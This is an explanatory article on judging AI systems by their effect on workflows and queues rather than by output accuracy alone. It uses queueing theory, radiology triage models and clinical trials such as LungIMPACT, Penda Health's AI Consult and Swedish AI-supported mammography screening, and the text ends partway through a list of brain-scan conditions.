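# Evaluating AI by its effects on workflows rather than by its individual outputs

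## Output accuracy, workflows and queues

Workflow evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) studies how an AI system affects the process in which people use it. The process may be reading hospital scans, settling insurance claims or reviewing code changes, and each unit of work in it is a case. Most tests of AI systems leave the process out. The tester gives the system cases with known answers, counts how often it gets them right, and reports an output-level metric, which is a score for individual outputs. A workflow outcome is a result of the whole process, such as how long cases wait, how many staff hours they take, or whether a patient recovers. Either can improve without the other, because an output has no effect until somebody acts on it, and that person has limited hours and other cases to handle.

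In radiology, for example, triage software uses an AI model to check each new scan for one urgent condition, such as a bleed in the brain, and moves flagged scans up the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist still reads every scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such product in 2018, for suspected strokes. Accuracy describes how well the software sorts scans, but hospitals buy the software to get urgent patients seen sooner, which also depends on the reading list.

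### Measuring accuracy

FDA researchers collected the published accuracy figures of 82 triage products that the agency had cleared. The average sensitivity was 95% and the average specificity 89%, according to Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*. Suppose a product with exactly these figures processes 1,000 scans, of which 100 show the disease:

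| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 95 | 99 | 194 |
| AI does not flag it | 5 | 801 | 806 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the AI flags, here 95 of 100. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it leaves unflagged, here 801 of 900. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the disease, here 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, here 95 of 194, or 49%. So about half the flags are false alarms, even though sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 89%.

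Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single column of the table, so a change in prevalence leaves them roughly where they were. Positive predictive value comes from a row, which mixes the columns. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

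If prevalence were 1% instead of 10%, the same software would have a positive predictive value of about 8%. Radiologists would open eleven or twelve false alarms for every real case it flagged, even though the model had not changed.

Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other, depending on the score someone chooses as the cut-off for raising a flag. Monaghan and colleagues show this with a blood-test measure for prostate cancer in 2,162 men. A low cut-off caught 98% of the significant cancers but correctly cleared only 16% of the men without one. A higher cut-off caught 72% and cleared 57%. Which cut-off is better depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

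Much of the published research on medical AI stops at this point. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) surveyed the papers on 173 products with European certification and classified them on a six-level scale of evidence, which runs from technical feasibility through stand-alone accuracy (level 2) to effects on diagnosis, treatment, patients and society. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier survey, with a cut-off of March 2023, 57% studied stand-alone accuracy and about 24% studied any of the four higher levels. Waiting time is not among the scale's typical measures.

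A newer review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. Of its 21 studies, 18 were retrospective and none assessed patient outcomes. The search was small, at 216 records, and some trials do follow patients further, though they are still the exception.

### Queues and Little's law

A queue forms when cases arrive while everyone who could handle them is busy. The mathematics of queues dates from the early twentieth century, when the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how much capacity a telephone system needed. Its terms "customers" and "servers" apply outside shops too. Green's chapter on hospital applications, *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, gives the example of a reading room, where the customers are the images waiting for a radiologist.

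Three numbers describe the simplest queue: the arrival rate, the mean service time (how long one case occupies one member of staff) and the number of staff. Together they determine utilisation, the share of working capacity in use:

utilisation = arrival rate × mean service time / number of staff

A lone radiologist who receives 4.8 scans an hour and needs 10 minutes for each is busy 80% of the time, a utilisation of 0.8. Utilisation must stay below 1, or the queue will keep growing. In Green's example, 10 patients an hour come to an emergency room where each clinician can treat 2 an hour. The room needs six clinicians, because five would have no slack to recover from busy spells. For a scan, waiting time is the time on the list before the radiologist starts reading it, and turnaround time is waiting time plus reading time.

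Little's law ties the length of a queue to the time people spend in it:

average number of cases in the system = arrival rate × average time in the system

If 4.8 scans arrive each hour and each spends an average of 50 minutes in the system, including both waiting and reading, then by Little's law the system holds 4 scans on average. The law also gives the average time when the number of items and the arrival rate are known. If an office has 600 open claims and receives 40 new ones a day, a claim takes 15 days on average, and the manager can calculate this without timing any claims.

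The proof of Little's law starts with the total time that all cases spend in a process over a day. Dividing that total by the length of the day gives the average number of cases present, and dividing it by the number of cases gives the average time per case. The average number present therefore equals the average time per case multiplied by the number of cases per day, which is the arrival rate. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains the physical reason, which is that a customer standing in line adds to the count and accumulates waiting time at the same moment. The proof doesn't depend on the order of service or on a steady flow of arrivals.

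Little also warns that the law is useful for measurement, not forecasting. It relates the averages of a day that has already happened. Predicting how long cases will wait after a change requires a model of how randomly they arrive and how much the work on them varies.

### Why waits climb near full capacity

If a scan arrived exactly every 12.5 minutes and took exactly 10 minutes to read, no scan would ever wait. Real scans arrive in clumps, and some take far longer to read than others. The radiologist cannot save idle time from a quiet spell for the next rush. As Foster, Hosking and Ziya (2010) explain in *A Spoonful of Math Helps the Medicine Go Down*, this is why queues often perform much worse than the average load suggests.

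The standard starting model has one server, who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive independently of one another, and service times follow an exponential distribution, which has many short values and a few long ones. Write u for utilisation and L for the average number of cases in the system. A new case finds L cases ahead of it on average, and each of them needs one mean service time. (That holds even for the case in progress, because under an exponential distribution the time already spent on a case tells nothing about the time remaining.) The new case therefore waits L service times and spends L + 1 in the system, counting its own. Little's law then gives L = u(L + 1), and so:

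mean wait = u / (1 − u) service times

The mean wait is 0.43 service times at u = 0.3, 4 at u = 0.8 and 19 at u = 0.95. For the radiologist with 10-minute scans, these waits are about 4 minutes, 40 minutes and more than three hours. An increase of less than one scan an hour, from 4.8 to 5.7, raises the wait from 40 minutes to more than three hours.

The same curve determines how much a faster reading time shortens the wait. Suppose the same AI tool cuts the reading time per scan from 10 minutes to 9 in two hospitals. The mean wait drops from 190 minutes to about 53 in the hospital with an initial utilisation of 0.95, but by only about one minute in the hospital with an initial utilisation of 0.3.

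Triage software shows the same pattern. Thompson and colleagues calculated how much waiting time prioritisation saves a diseased patient when one radiologist reads 10-minute scans, prevalence is 10% and the software has the average accuracy in the table above. At a utilisation of 0.3, it saves only a few minutes because the mean wait is about 4 minutes. At 0.8, it saves roughly 36 minutes of a 40-minute mean wait. Sensitivity and specificity can't reveal this difference because they are the same in both clinics.

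Green describes an "elbow" in the curve, beyond which small increases in utilisation cause large increases in delay. Its position depends on the system's variability and size. If every scan took the same time to read, the mean wait in the one-server model would halve. When two radiologists share one list at a utilisation of 0.8, scans wait about 18 minutes instead of 40, because one radiologist can keep reading while the other is busy with a long case. These formulas also assume a steady state with a constant arrival rate. If a department is idle at night and overloaded at noon, its average utilisation describes neither period, so an analyst has to treat the busy hours separately.

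### Why accuracy may not predict the workflow outcome

The bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits the whole process. If the AI speeds up a different step, cases may leave that step sooner only to wait at the next one. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in England, tested AI prioritisation of chest X-rays. The median time to a report fell from 47 to 34.1 hours, but the times to a CT scan and to a lung cancer diagnosis did not measurably change (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*).

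Helping one case can delay another. If flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read, reordering them does not change how many are in the system. By Little's law, the average time a scan spends there does not change either, so the time saved on flagged scans is added to the others. This delays the 5 diseased scans in the table that the AI missed, because they now wait behind 99 false alarms as well as the correctly flagged scans.

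Checking AI outputs and correcting the bad ones takes time from the people the AI was meant to relieve. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose AI drafts take almost no human time to produce, though some errors get past review and return as repair work. In their model, the AI can help an overloaded team keep up only if it handles enough of the cases and if review plus expected repair takes less human time than doing the case by hand, which is a much harder test than producing a draft quickly.

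People may also ignore the output, or change how they work because of it. Woznitza and colleagues raise the "cry wolf" problem, in which readers who have opened too many false alarms stop trusting the flags. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, by contrast, it is rational for busy reviewers to let more drafts through unchecked, so the error rate of the finished work depends partly on the length of the queue.

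### What output-level metrics are good for

Accuracy is still worth measuring, and measuring it is cheap and quick. A developer can run a model over an archive of old scans without changing anyone's care, whereas LungIMPACT needed five hospital trusts and almost a year and a half of X-rays.

Accuracy figures also carry over between sites better than most workflow outcomes, which depend on local staffing. Sensitivity and specificity are the right figures to compare, because predictive value changes with how common the condition is. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, whose positive predictive value is 82% where half the people have the condition and 19% where one in twenty does. A difference in predictive value between two products might therefore reflect only a difference between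 the populations tested. Even sensitivity and specificity hold steady only when the patients, settings and reference standard are similar. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues cite an earlier review of 535 deep-learning studies in which, where a comparison was possible, performance on data from outside the development set fell by 6% on average and by 44% in the worst case.

Output-level metrics are also good at locating faults, which waiting times cannot do. Experts in LungIMPACT reviewed X-rays on which the AI and the radiology report disagreed, and scored the AI separately for each kind of finding. Its sensitivity was 0.87 for fluid around the lung and 0.29 for a widened mediastinum, the central compartment of the chest. These figures understate the AI's overall performance because they cover only disputed images, but a developer can use them to decide which findings to work on first.

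Finally, every workflow model uses accuracy figures as inputs. The share of scans that are moved up the queue is prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity), which comes to 19.4% in the table, and Thompson and colleagues calculate waiting times from it. For AI that drafts text or code, Bartolucci and Vivo caution that benchmark scores do not correspond one-to-one to the inputs of their model. A benchmark may give the error rate of the raw draft, but the model uses quantities that have to be measured in the workplace: the minutes a reviewer spends on the draft, the chance that an error survives the review, and the hours it takes to fix afterwards.

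## Mapping the process and choosing what to measure

Analysts usually start collecting the inputs for a workflow model by drawing a process map, a diagram of every step a case goes through from the first request to the final result, including the waits between steps. The method began in manufacturing around 1930 and is now common in hospitals, according to *Process mapping in clinical healthcare settings in low-income and lower-middle-income countries*. *Process mapping in healthcare*, a review by Antonacci, Lennox and colleagues (2021), proposes quality criteria for the method and divides the work into five stages, which *Centering the role of community health workers in social risk screening* lists as planning, gathering data, drawing the map, interpreting it and applying the results.

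A process map shows the most time an AI system could save and where that saving might be lost before it reaches the patient or customer.

### Drawing the map

The analyst picks one type of case and follows a few real examples from start to finish. At each step, the analyst asks staff what they do with the case, where it came from and who gets it next. *Preparing for the Implementation of Long-Acting Injectable Cabotegravir for HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis* describes how researchers in Brazil did this before clinics introduced a new injectable drug. They interviewed staff to draft a map for each site, invited more staff to criticise the draft in web meetings, and then asked the same people to check the revised map for missing steps.

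Each step needs three timestamps: when the case arrives, when someone starts on it and when they finish. If the software records only the finish, the analyst can calculate turnaround time but can't separate waiting from work. To do that, the analyst may have to sit with the staff and time a sample of cases. The two need to be separated because AI that drafts a report shortens the work, while AI that reorders the list of cases changes only the waits.

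The analyst also records how many cases reach each step and how many the staff there can handle. The table gives invented figures for a hospital that takes 500 chest X-rays a week for family doctors.

| Step | Cases arriving per week | Capacity per week | Utilisation | Mean time at the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the X-ray | 500 | 625 | 0.80 | 2 days |
| CT scan | 50 | 52 | 0.96 | 15 days |
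| Clinic visit, biopsy and diagnosis | 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 20 days |

The CT scanner is the bottleneck because it has the least spare capacity, even though it handles only a tenth as many patients as the reporting step. The last step takes longer because of two delays that hiring more staff would not shorten. A laboratory needs several days to process a biopsy, and if the specialists meet once a week to agree on diagnoses, patients wait an average of three and a half days for the next meeting, even when the agenda is half empty.

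A patient who goes through all three steps spends 37 days in the process on average. (The mean times for the separate steps add up to the mean for the whole journey, but median times don't.) AI that made reporting instant would save two of the 37 days.

It could also make the total longer by sending more people to CT. With 52 slots a week, the one-server formula from the previous section gives a mean wait of 25 service times for 50 weekly requests and 51 service times for 51 requests. One extra CT request a week, out of 500 X-rays, would therefore double the wait. CT appointments vary less in length than the formula assumes, so real waits would be shorter but would rise in the same way.

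### Choosing the outcomes

The primary outcome is the result that evaluators name in advance as the main test of whether a system works. It should come later in the workflow than the step the AI changes. For example, reporting time is a poor primary outcome for an AI that moves some X-rays up the reporting list, because staff will almost certainly report those X-rays sooner even if no patient gets a diagnosis sooner.

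Later outcomes matter more to patients, but they are harder to measure because fewer cases reach them and many things besides the AI affect them. In England, about 6 in every 1,000 chest X-rays from family doctors lead to a lung cancer diagnosis, so a trial that measures time to diagnosis needs nearly 100,000 X-rays to include 600 diagnoses. A reasonable compromise is to measure the earliest outcome that the person served would notice, and to time the steps before it so that evaluators can explain a disappointing result.

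Evaluators also need guard measures, which show whether improving the primary outcome makes other results worse. When AI reorders a queue, the obvious guard measure is the delay to cases it does not flag. Unflagged cases are a different mix from all cases, so a fair comparison uses only the cases that the AI would have left unflagged in the group without prioritisation. Identifying those cases requires running the AI on that group too.

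Evaluators should count the staff time spent checking the AI's output and dismissing false alarms, as well as the time the AI saves. They need to track rework for longer, because an error that passes review may not surface for weeks. They can count reopened claims, repeated scans or reversed code changes over a fixed period after each case closes.

Waiting times need more than one summary figure. Suppose three scans wait 40, 50 and 60 minutes, and after the queue is reordered, they wait 10, 40 and 100. The mean is still 50 minutes, but the median has dropped from 50 to 40. A hospital that published only the median would report a 20% improvement. Reporting the mean and the slowest tenth of cases too would show that one patient now waits 100 minutes.

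### LungIMPACT

In LungIMPACT, the English trial of AI prioritisation, Woznitza and colleagues chose to measure two outcomes beyond the reporting step: the time from X-ray to CT scan and the time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis. They analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors requested between July 2023 and December 2024 at five NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals in England. Each trust turned AI prioritisation on for some days and off for others, in random order, which evened out differences in staffing.

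A commercial product called qXR checked every X-ray, whether prioritisation was on or off that day, and the person writing the report could see its marks. When prioritisation was on, qXR also sent an alert to the worklist if it suspected an abnormality, so that staff could report that X-ray straight away. Because staff had the AI's findings either way, the trial could measure what prioritisation added but not the effect of having AI at all.

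The table gives median times, measured from the X-ray. The ratio compares the geometric mean times on the two kinds of day, which give less weight to a few very long waits than ordinary averages do. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Time from X-ray to | "Off" days | "On" days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
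| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

Only the reporting time clearly changed, and mostly for X-rays near the front of the list. The fastest quarter had a report within 6.6 hours, compared with 15.8 on "off" days, but the slowest quarter still took more than 93 hours, compared with 99. These times combine flagged and unflagged X-rays, so they don't show whether the unflagged ones waited longer. The team could work this out, because the AI checked the X-rays on "off" days too.

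The trial's estimate of the effect on time to diagnosis comes from the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer. Its confidence interval runs from about eight days faster to seven days slower. Woznitza and colleagues call the absence of an effect conclusive, which is fair for a large effect, but the interval doesn't rule out a difference of a few days.

The trial was designed to detect a reduction of ten days. The median report took about two days, so faster reporting alone could not have saved ten. Most of that reduction would have had to come from later steps in the pathway, such as patients getting a CT scan during the same visit.

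Time to CT, a primary outcome, was hard to define. Its median was longer than the median time to diagnosis, even though the scan normally comes first, because the two figures cover different people. The CT figure includes 13,347 patients who had any CT scan after their X-ray, many for unrelated reasons such as a later emergency visit. When the team checked records by hand, they found that no CT scan more than 14 days after the X-ray had resulted from it. Only 2,766 scans fell within the 14 days, so about four in five of the scans counted did not result from the X-ray that the AI had checked.

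Woznitza and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the scans done within 14 days, and the median was 8 days in both groups. That cut-off causes a different problem, because a scan that prioritisation moved from day 20 to day 13 would enter the analysis as a slow one. The share of all patients who had a CT scan within 14 days avoids this problem. It was 3.4% on "on" days (1,452 of 42,833 patients) and 3.0% on "off" days (1,314 of 44,112). This share was not one of the trial's planned outcomes, and diagnosis came no sooner, so the difference is weak evidence of a benefit.

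### Why faster reports did not lead to faster diagnoses

Woznitza and colleagues think reporting did not speed up enough to change what happened next, probably because the trusts lacked the capacity to report flagged X-rays immediately and arrange the follow-up tests. National waiting times fit this explanation. In April 2025, the median wait in England was 2 days for the report on a chest X-ray requested by a family doctor and 15 days for a chest CT. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. In the whole trial, only 172 CT scans took place on the same day as the X-ray, 88 on "on" days and 84 on "off" days.

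One objection is that the hospitals didn't change the rest of the pathway. Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* concludes that hospitals must improve the pathway if AI is to pick out cases for a second look. However, the trial's ISRCTN registry entry mentioned a quicker route, in which staff might ask patients to wait for the result on "on" days and refer them for a same-day CT "if possible".

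The team replies that compulsory immediate review would have changed the pathway, with effects that had little to do with AI. Staff could review X-rays immediately on both kinds of day. This is a good defence of the trial, but the design limits what hospitals can learn from it. A hospital that wants to add prioritisation to its present pathway should expect little benefit, but LungIMPACT doesn't show whether AI would help if the hospital also opened same-day CT slots. Finding out would take a trial with four groups, combining AI or no AI with same-day CT or the usual wait.

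There is evidence that same-day CT can make diagnosis much faster. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes radioX, an earlier trial that compared two ways of reporting 8,682 chest X-rays at one London hospital, without AI prioritisation. In randomly chosen half-day sessions, a specially trained radiographer reported each X-ray before the patient left, and the hospital offered a same-day CT scan if the image looked suspicious. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days in those sessions and 63 days in sessions with standard reporting.

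The time saved on reporting explains little of that 31-day difference, because the median report in the standard sessions took only one hour. The immediate report helped because the patient was still in the building and could go straight to the scanner. An hour later, the patient may have gone home and then has to wait for an appointment. In LungIMPACT, cutting the median reporting time from 47 hours to 34 didn't let patients go straight to the scanner, because they had gone home in either case.

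The size of the effect in radioX is less certain. Only 49 patients had lung cancer, and the difference was almost three times the 11 days the team had expected. The slowest quarter of patients with cancer waited at least 70 days after an immediate report and at least 78 after a standard one. A nearby hospital with standard reporting also had a median wait of 63 days, which supports the comparison, but it had only 11 cancers.

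An interim result from LungIMPACT had also looked promising. At a radiology conference in late 2024, Woznitza reported a median time to CT of 27 days with prioritisation and 32 days without. Carey, in *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, gave this as a 27% reduction, though the medians differ by only 16%. In the full trial, both medians were 53 days. Both early figures may have been lower because the interim patients had had less time to undergo later, unrelated scans. The interim analysis also found no difference in time to diagnosis among 191 cancers, so that measure was already a better guide than time to CT.

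### Better decisions in Kenyan clinics

AI can also improve a decision without changing the order of the work. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. Penda's clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, type notes during each visit. The tool uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem.

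*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI decision support tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. A panel of family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

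Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the physicians were partly rating the AI's text. Measures of what officers did for their patients changed less, with no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria prescriptions or starting treatment for high blood pressure. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in about 20% of those cases and partly in 57%.

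The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a difference in either direction.

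The raw and adjusted figures can disagree because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 were in the group without AI. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where officers with AI saw most of the patients, the AI group would look worse overall even if it did better within each clinic. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each was very uncertain.

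Could the trial have detected a plausible benefit? If p is the failure rate without AI and q is the rate with it, a standard approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is:

7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. They multiplied the required number of patients by 1.5 to allow for similarities between patients of the same officer, and also allowed for losing 10% of patients to follow-up. With these adjustments, the formula gives about 7,700 patients in total, and they aimed for 9,000.

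A halving was optimistic. An earlier study of an almost identical tool, covering nearly 40,000 visits to Penda clinics, found that diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. If every treatment failure came from a diagnostic error, a 16% reduction in those errors would lower the failure rate from 2% to about 1.7%. Detecting that drop would take about 92,000 patients by the same formula, and the actual trial had only about a 15% chance of detecting it. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, gives a higher figure, about 139,000 people, in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

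The trial was therefore too small to settle whether better decisions led to healthier patients. It was more informative about time and cost. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about 4 cents per patient, less than the roughly 15 cents clinics saved on antibiotics. Agweyu and colleagues leave open what the primary outcome should be for a general-purpose tool in primary care, where outcomes for any single disease would not capture the benefit and serious harm is rare.

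### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a different rule in almost 106,000 women. AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

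This rule directly reduced the radiologists' work, so the saving didn't depend on capacity at a later step. They carried out 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. The number of consensus meetings, where two radiologists decide together, is a useful guard measure because a single reader might have passed on more doubtful cases. That number barely changed (2,023 with AI and 1,958 without).

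However, the trial measured the number of readings, not the hours they took. A high-risk mammogram with several AI marks may take much longer to read than an ordinary one. Hernström and colleagues expect the reduction in readings to free radiologists for more complex work with patients, but a hospital would need to time the readings before changing its staffing.

Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). Finding more cancers is not always better, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and treating those cancers harms the patient. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

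Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. They had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. It was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, just within that limit. The trial supports using fewer readings, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presented the 12% difference simply as a reduction.

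Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers may be ones that would otherwise have been found at a later screening round, and some may never have caused symptoms. Distinguishing these possibilities requires longer follow-up.

### Types of outcome

| Outcome | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the step the AI touches, such as reporting time | Whether the AI sped up that step | Later steps may absorb the gain, and a median can hide longer waits for some cases |
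| Time to a later step, such as a CT scan | Whether the gain carries through the process | Cases may reach that step for unrelated reasons |
| Quality of notes or decisions | Whether the staff's recorded work changed | Raters may be judging text copied from the AI |
| Number of tasks, such as readings | How much work the AI removed | Tasks differ in length, and work may move to other staff |
| Number of problems found, such as cancers | Whether the process detects more | Some of the extra findings may be harmless |
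| Final result, such as treatment failure or interval cancer | Whether people are better off | The event may be too rare for the trial to detect a realistic benefit |

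## Calculating how AI prioritisation shifts waiting time

A hospital can estimate how triage software would change its reading list before buying it. Thompson and colleagues at the FDA built a queueing model for this. Its inputs are the software's sensitivity and specificity, the prevalence of the disease, the number of radiologists, their reading speed and the rate at which scans arrive. The model covers only the wait for a radiologist, so it can't show whether patients get treatment sooner.

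Van der Zee and Theil modelled the underlying problem, a queue with some wrongly assigned priorities, in 1961. *Scheduling with Predictions* (2022) places the FDA model in the same line of work.

### One list becomes two

Without the software, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival. With it, the radiologist reads unflagged scans only when no flagged scan is waiting. Thompson and colleagues assume that the radiologist stops reading an unflagged scan when a new scan is flagged, and later resumes at the same point. Flagged scans therefore never wait for unflagged ones and form a separate, much shorter queue.

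Because the software makes mistakes, some diseased patients end up in each queue. Write Se for sensitivity, W(flagged) for the mean wait of flagged scans and W(unflagged) for the mean wait of the rest. Then:

mean wait of diseased cases = Se × W(flagged) + (1 − Se) × W(unflagged)

The time saved is the mean wait when cases are taken in order of arrival, minus this figure. Disease-free cases have a matching formula, in which the share flagged is 1 − specificity.

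### A worked example

In this example, one radiologist needs 10 minutes per scan on average and has a utilisation of 0.8. Prevalence is 10%, sensitivity 95% and specificity 89%, as in the table of 1,000 scans in the first section. If the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, the mean wait is 40 minutes for everyone.

The software flags 19.4% of scans, so flagged scans alone occupy the radiologist for 0.8 × 0.194 = 0.155 of the time. The one-server formula applies to them as if the other scans did not exist:

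W(flagged) = 0.155 / (1 − 0.155) × 10 minutes = 1.8 minutes

The wait of the unflagged scans follows from Little's law. As the first section explained, reordering scans that take equally long to read leaves the mean wait over all of them unchanged, here at 40 minutes:

0.194 × 1.8 + 0.806 × W(unflagged) = 40

This gives 49.2 minutes for an unflagged scan, including any time it sits half-read during an interruption. The mean wait is 0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 49.2 = 4.2 minutes for diseased cases and 44.0 minutes for disease-free ones. With the software, diseased patients wait 35.8 minutes less on average, and the others wait 4.0 minutes more.

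The next table adds up the minutes over 1,000 scans.

| Group | Scans | Mean wait with AI (minutes) | Change in total waiting (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 95 | 1.8 | −3,625 |
| Diseased, missed | 5 | 49.2 | +46 |
| Disease-free, flagged | 99 | 1.8 | −3,778 |
| Disease-free, not flagged | 801 | 49.2 | +7,358 |
| All | 1,000 | 40.0 | 0 |

The AI shifts about 7,400 minutes of waiting from flagged scans to unflagged ones without reducing the total. Slightly more than half of the time saved on flagged scans goes to false alarms. Still, 95 sick people skip a 40-minute queue, while 801 people wait nine minutes longer. This trade-off is worthwhile if a minute's delay harms a patient with the disease more than a patient without it.

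Thompson and colleagues also estimate how the time saved would affect patients' health. They use an analysis of stroke trials in which 3.9% of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes sooner they were treated. If that benefit scales linearly, saving 35.8 minutes would reduce disability for about 9% of stroke patients. This assumes that every minute saved in reading scans brings treatment forward by a minute, but in LungIMPACT, faster reports did not lead to measurably faster diagnoses.

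### Changing one input at a time

Each row of this table changes the worked example in one respect. The savings come from unrounded waits.

| Change to the example | Mean wait in order of arrival (minutes) | Mean wait of diseased cases with AI (minutes) | Saving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 4.2 | 35.8 |
| Sensitivity 99%, specificity 95% | 40.0 | 1.8 | 38.2 |
| Perfect accuracy | 40.0 | 0.9 | 39.1 |
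| Prevalence 1% | 40.0 | 3.3 | 36.7 |
| Prevalence 50% | 40.0 | 10.8 | 29.2 |
| Utilisation 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Utilisation 0.95 | 190.0 | 13.9 | 176.1 |
| Second radiologist, same number of scans | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

A much more accurate product adds less than two and a half minutes to the saving, and a perfect one adds little more than three. The average product already achieves nine-tenths of the saving that prioritisation can produce on this list. Most of the improvement in the second row comes from the higher sensitivity, because a missed patient waits 49 minutes and a few such waits raise the average a lot. In the original example, the AI misses 5% of diseased patients, and their waits account for more than half of the 4.2-minute mean.

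Accuracy does matter when it is poor, because diseased patients wait less only if the AI flags a larger share of them than of healthy people. Software that flagged scans at random would not shorten their wait. Nor would software that flagged every scan, since the scans would still be read in order of arrival.

Prevalence has surprisingly little effect on the time saved. At 1% prevalence, only 8% of flags are correct, but diseased patients save slightly more time than at the higher prevalence, because fewer scans are flagged in total and each flagged scan waits behind fewer others. The model leaves out the "cry wolf" problem, which such a high share of false alarms could make worse.

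Workload matters far more. The same software saves 3.4 minutes in a quiet department and almost three hours in an overloaded one. The overloaded department also has the largest increase in waiting time for patients whom the AI misses, from 190 minutes to 235.

In the last row, a second radiologist shares the original 4.8 scans an hour, which halves utilisation to 0.4. Without any AI, everyone's mean wait falls to 1.9 minutes. That is shorter than the 4.2 minutes that diseased patients wait with one radiologist and the AI, and nobody has to wait longer to pay for it. A radiologist costs more than a software licence, of course, and both would be idle 60% of the time. But a hospital that compares the software only with its present list will not notice the alternative. (Thompson and colleagues' own curves for two radiologists keep utilisation fixed, which means that the pair handles twice as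 many scans. At 0.8, the saving is then about 16 minutes.)

For the same settings, their paper's text gives savings of about 2 minutes at a utilisation of 0.3 and about an hour at 0.8. A one-hour saving is impossible with one radiologist and 10-minute scans, because patients waited only 40 minutes to begin with. The paper's summary plot shows a saving of roughly 36 minutes at 0.8, which agrees with the formula.

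### Several diseases on one list

So far, "disease-free" has meant free of the one disease the software looks for, but a patient in that group may have something else that is just as urgent. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the FDA model to lists with several diseases and several AI tools.

Their main example is a list of brain scans with three conditions:

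- a blocked large artery, the cause of many severe strokes, which doctors look for on CT scans with contrast dye
- a subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding between the brain and its outer covering
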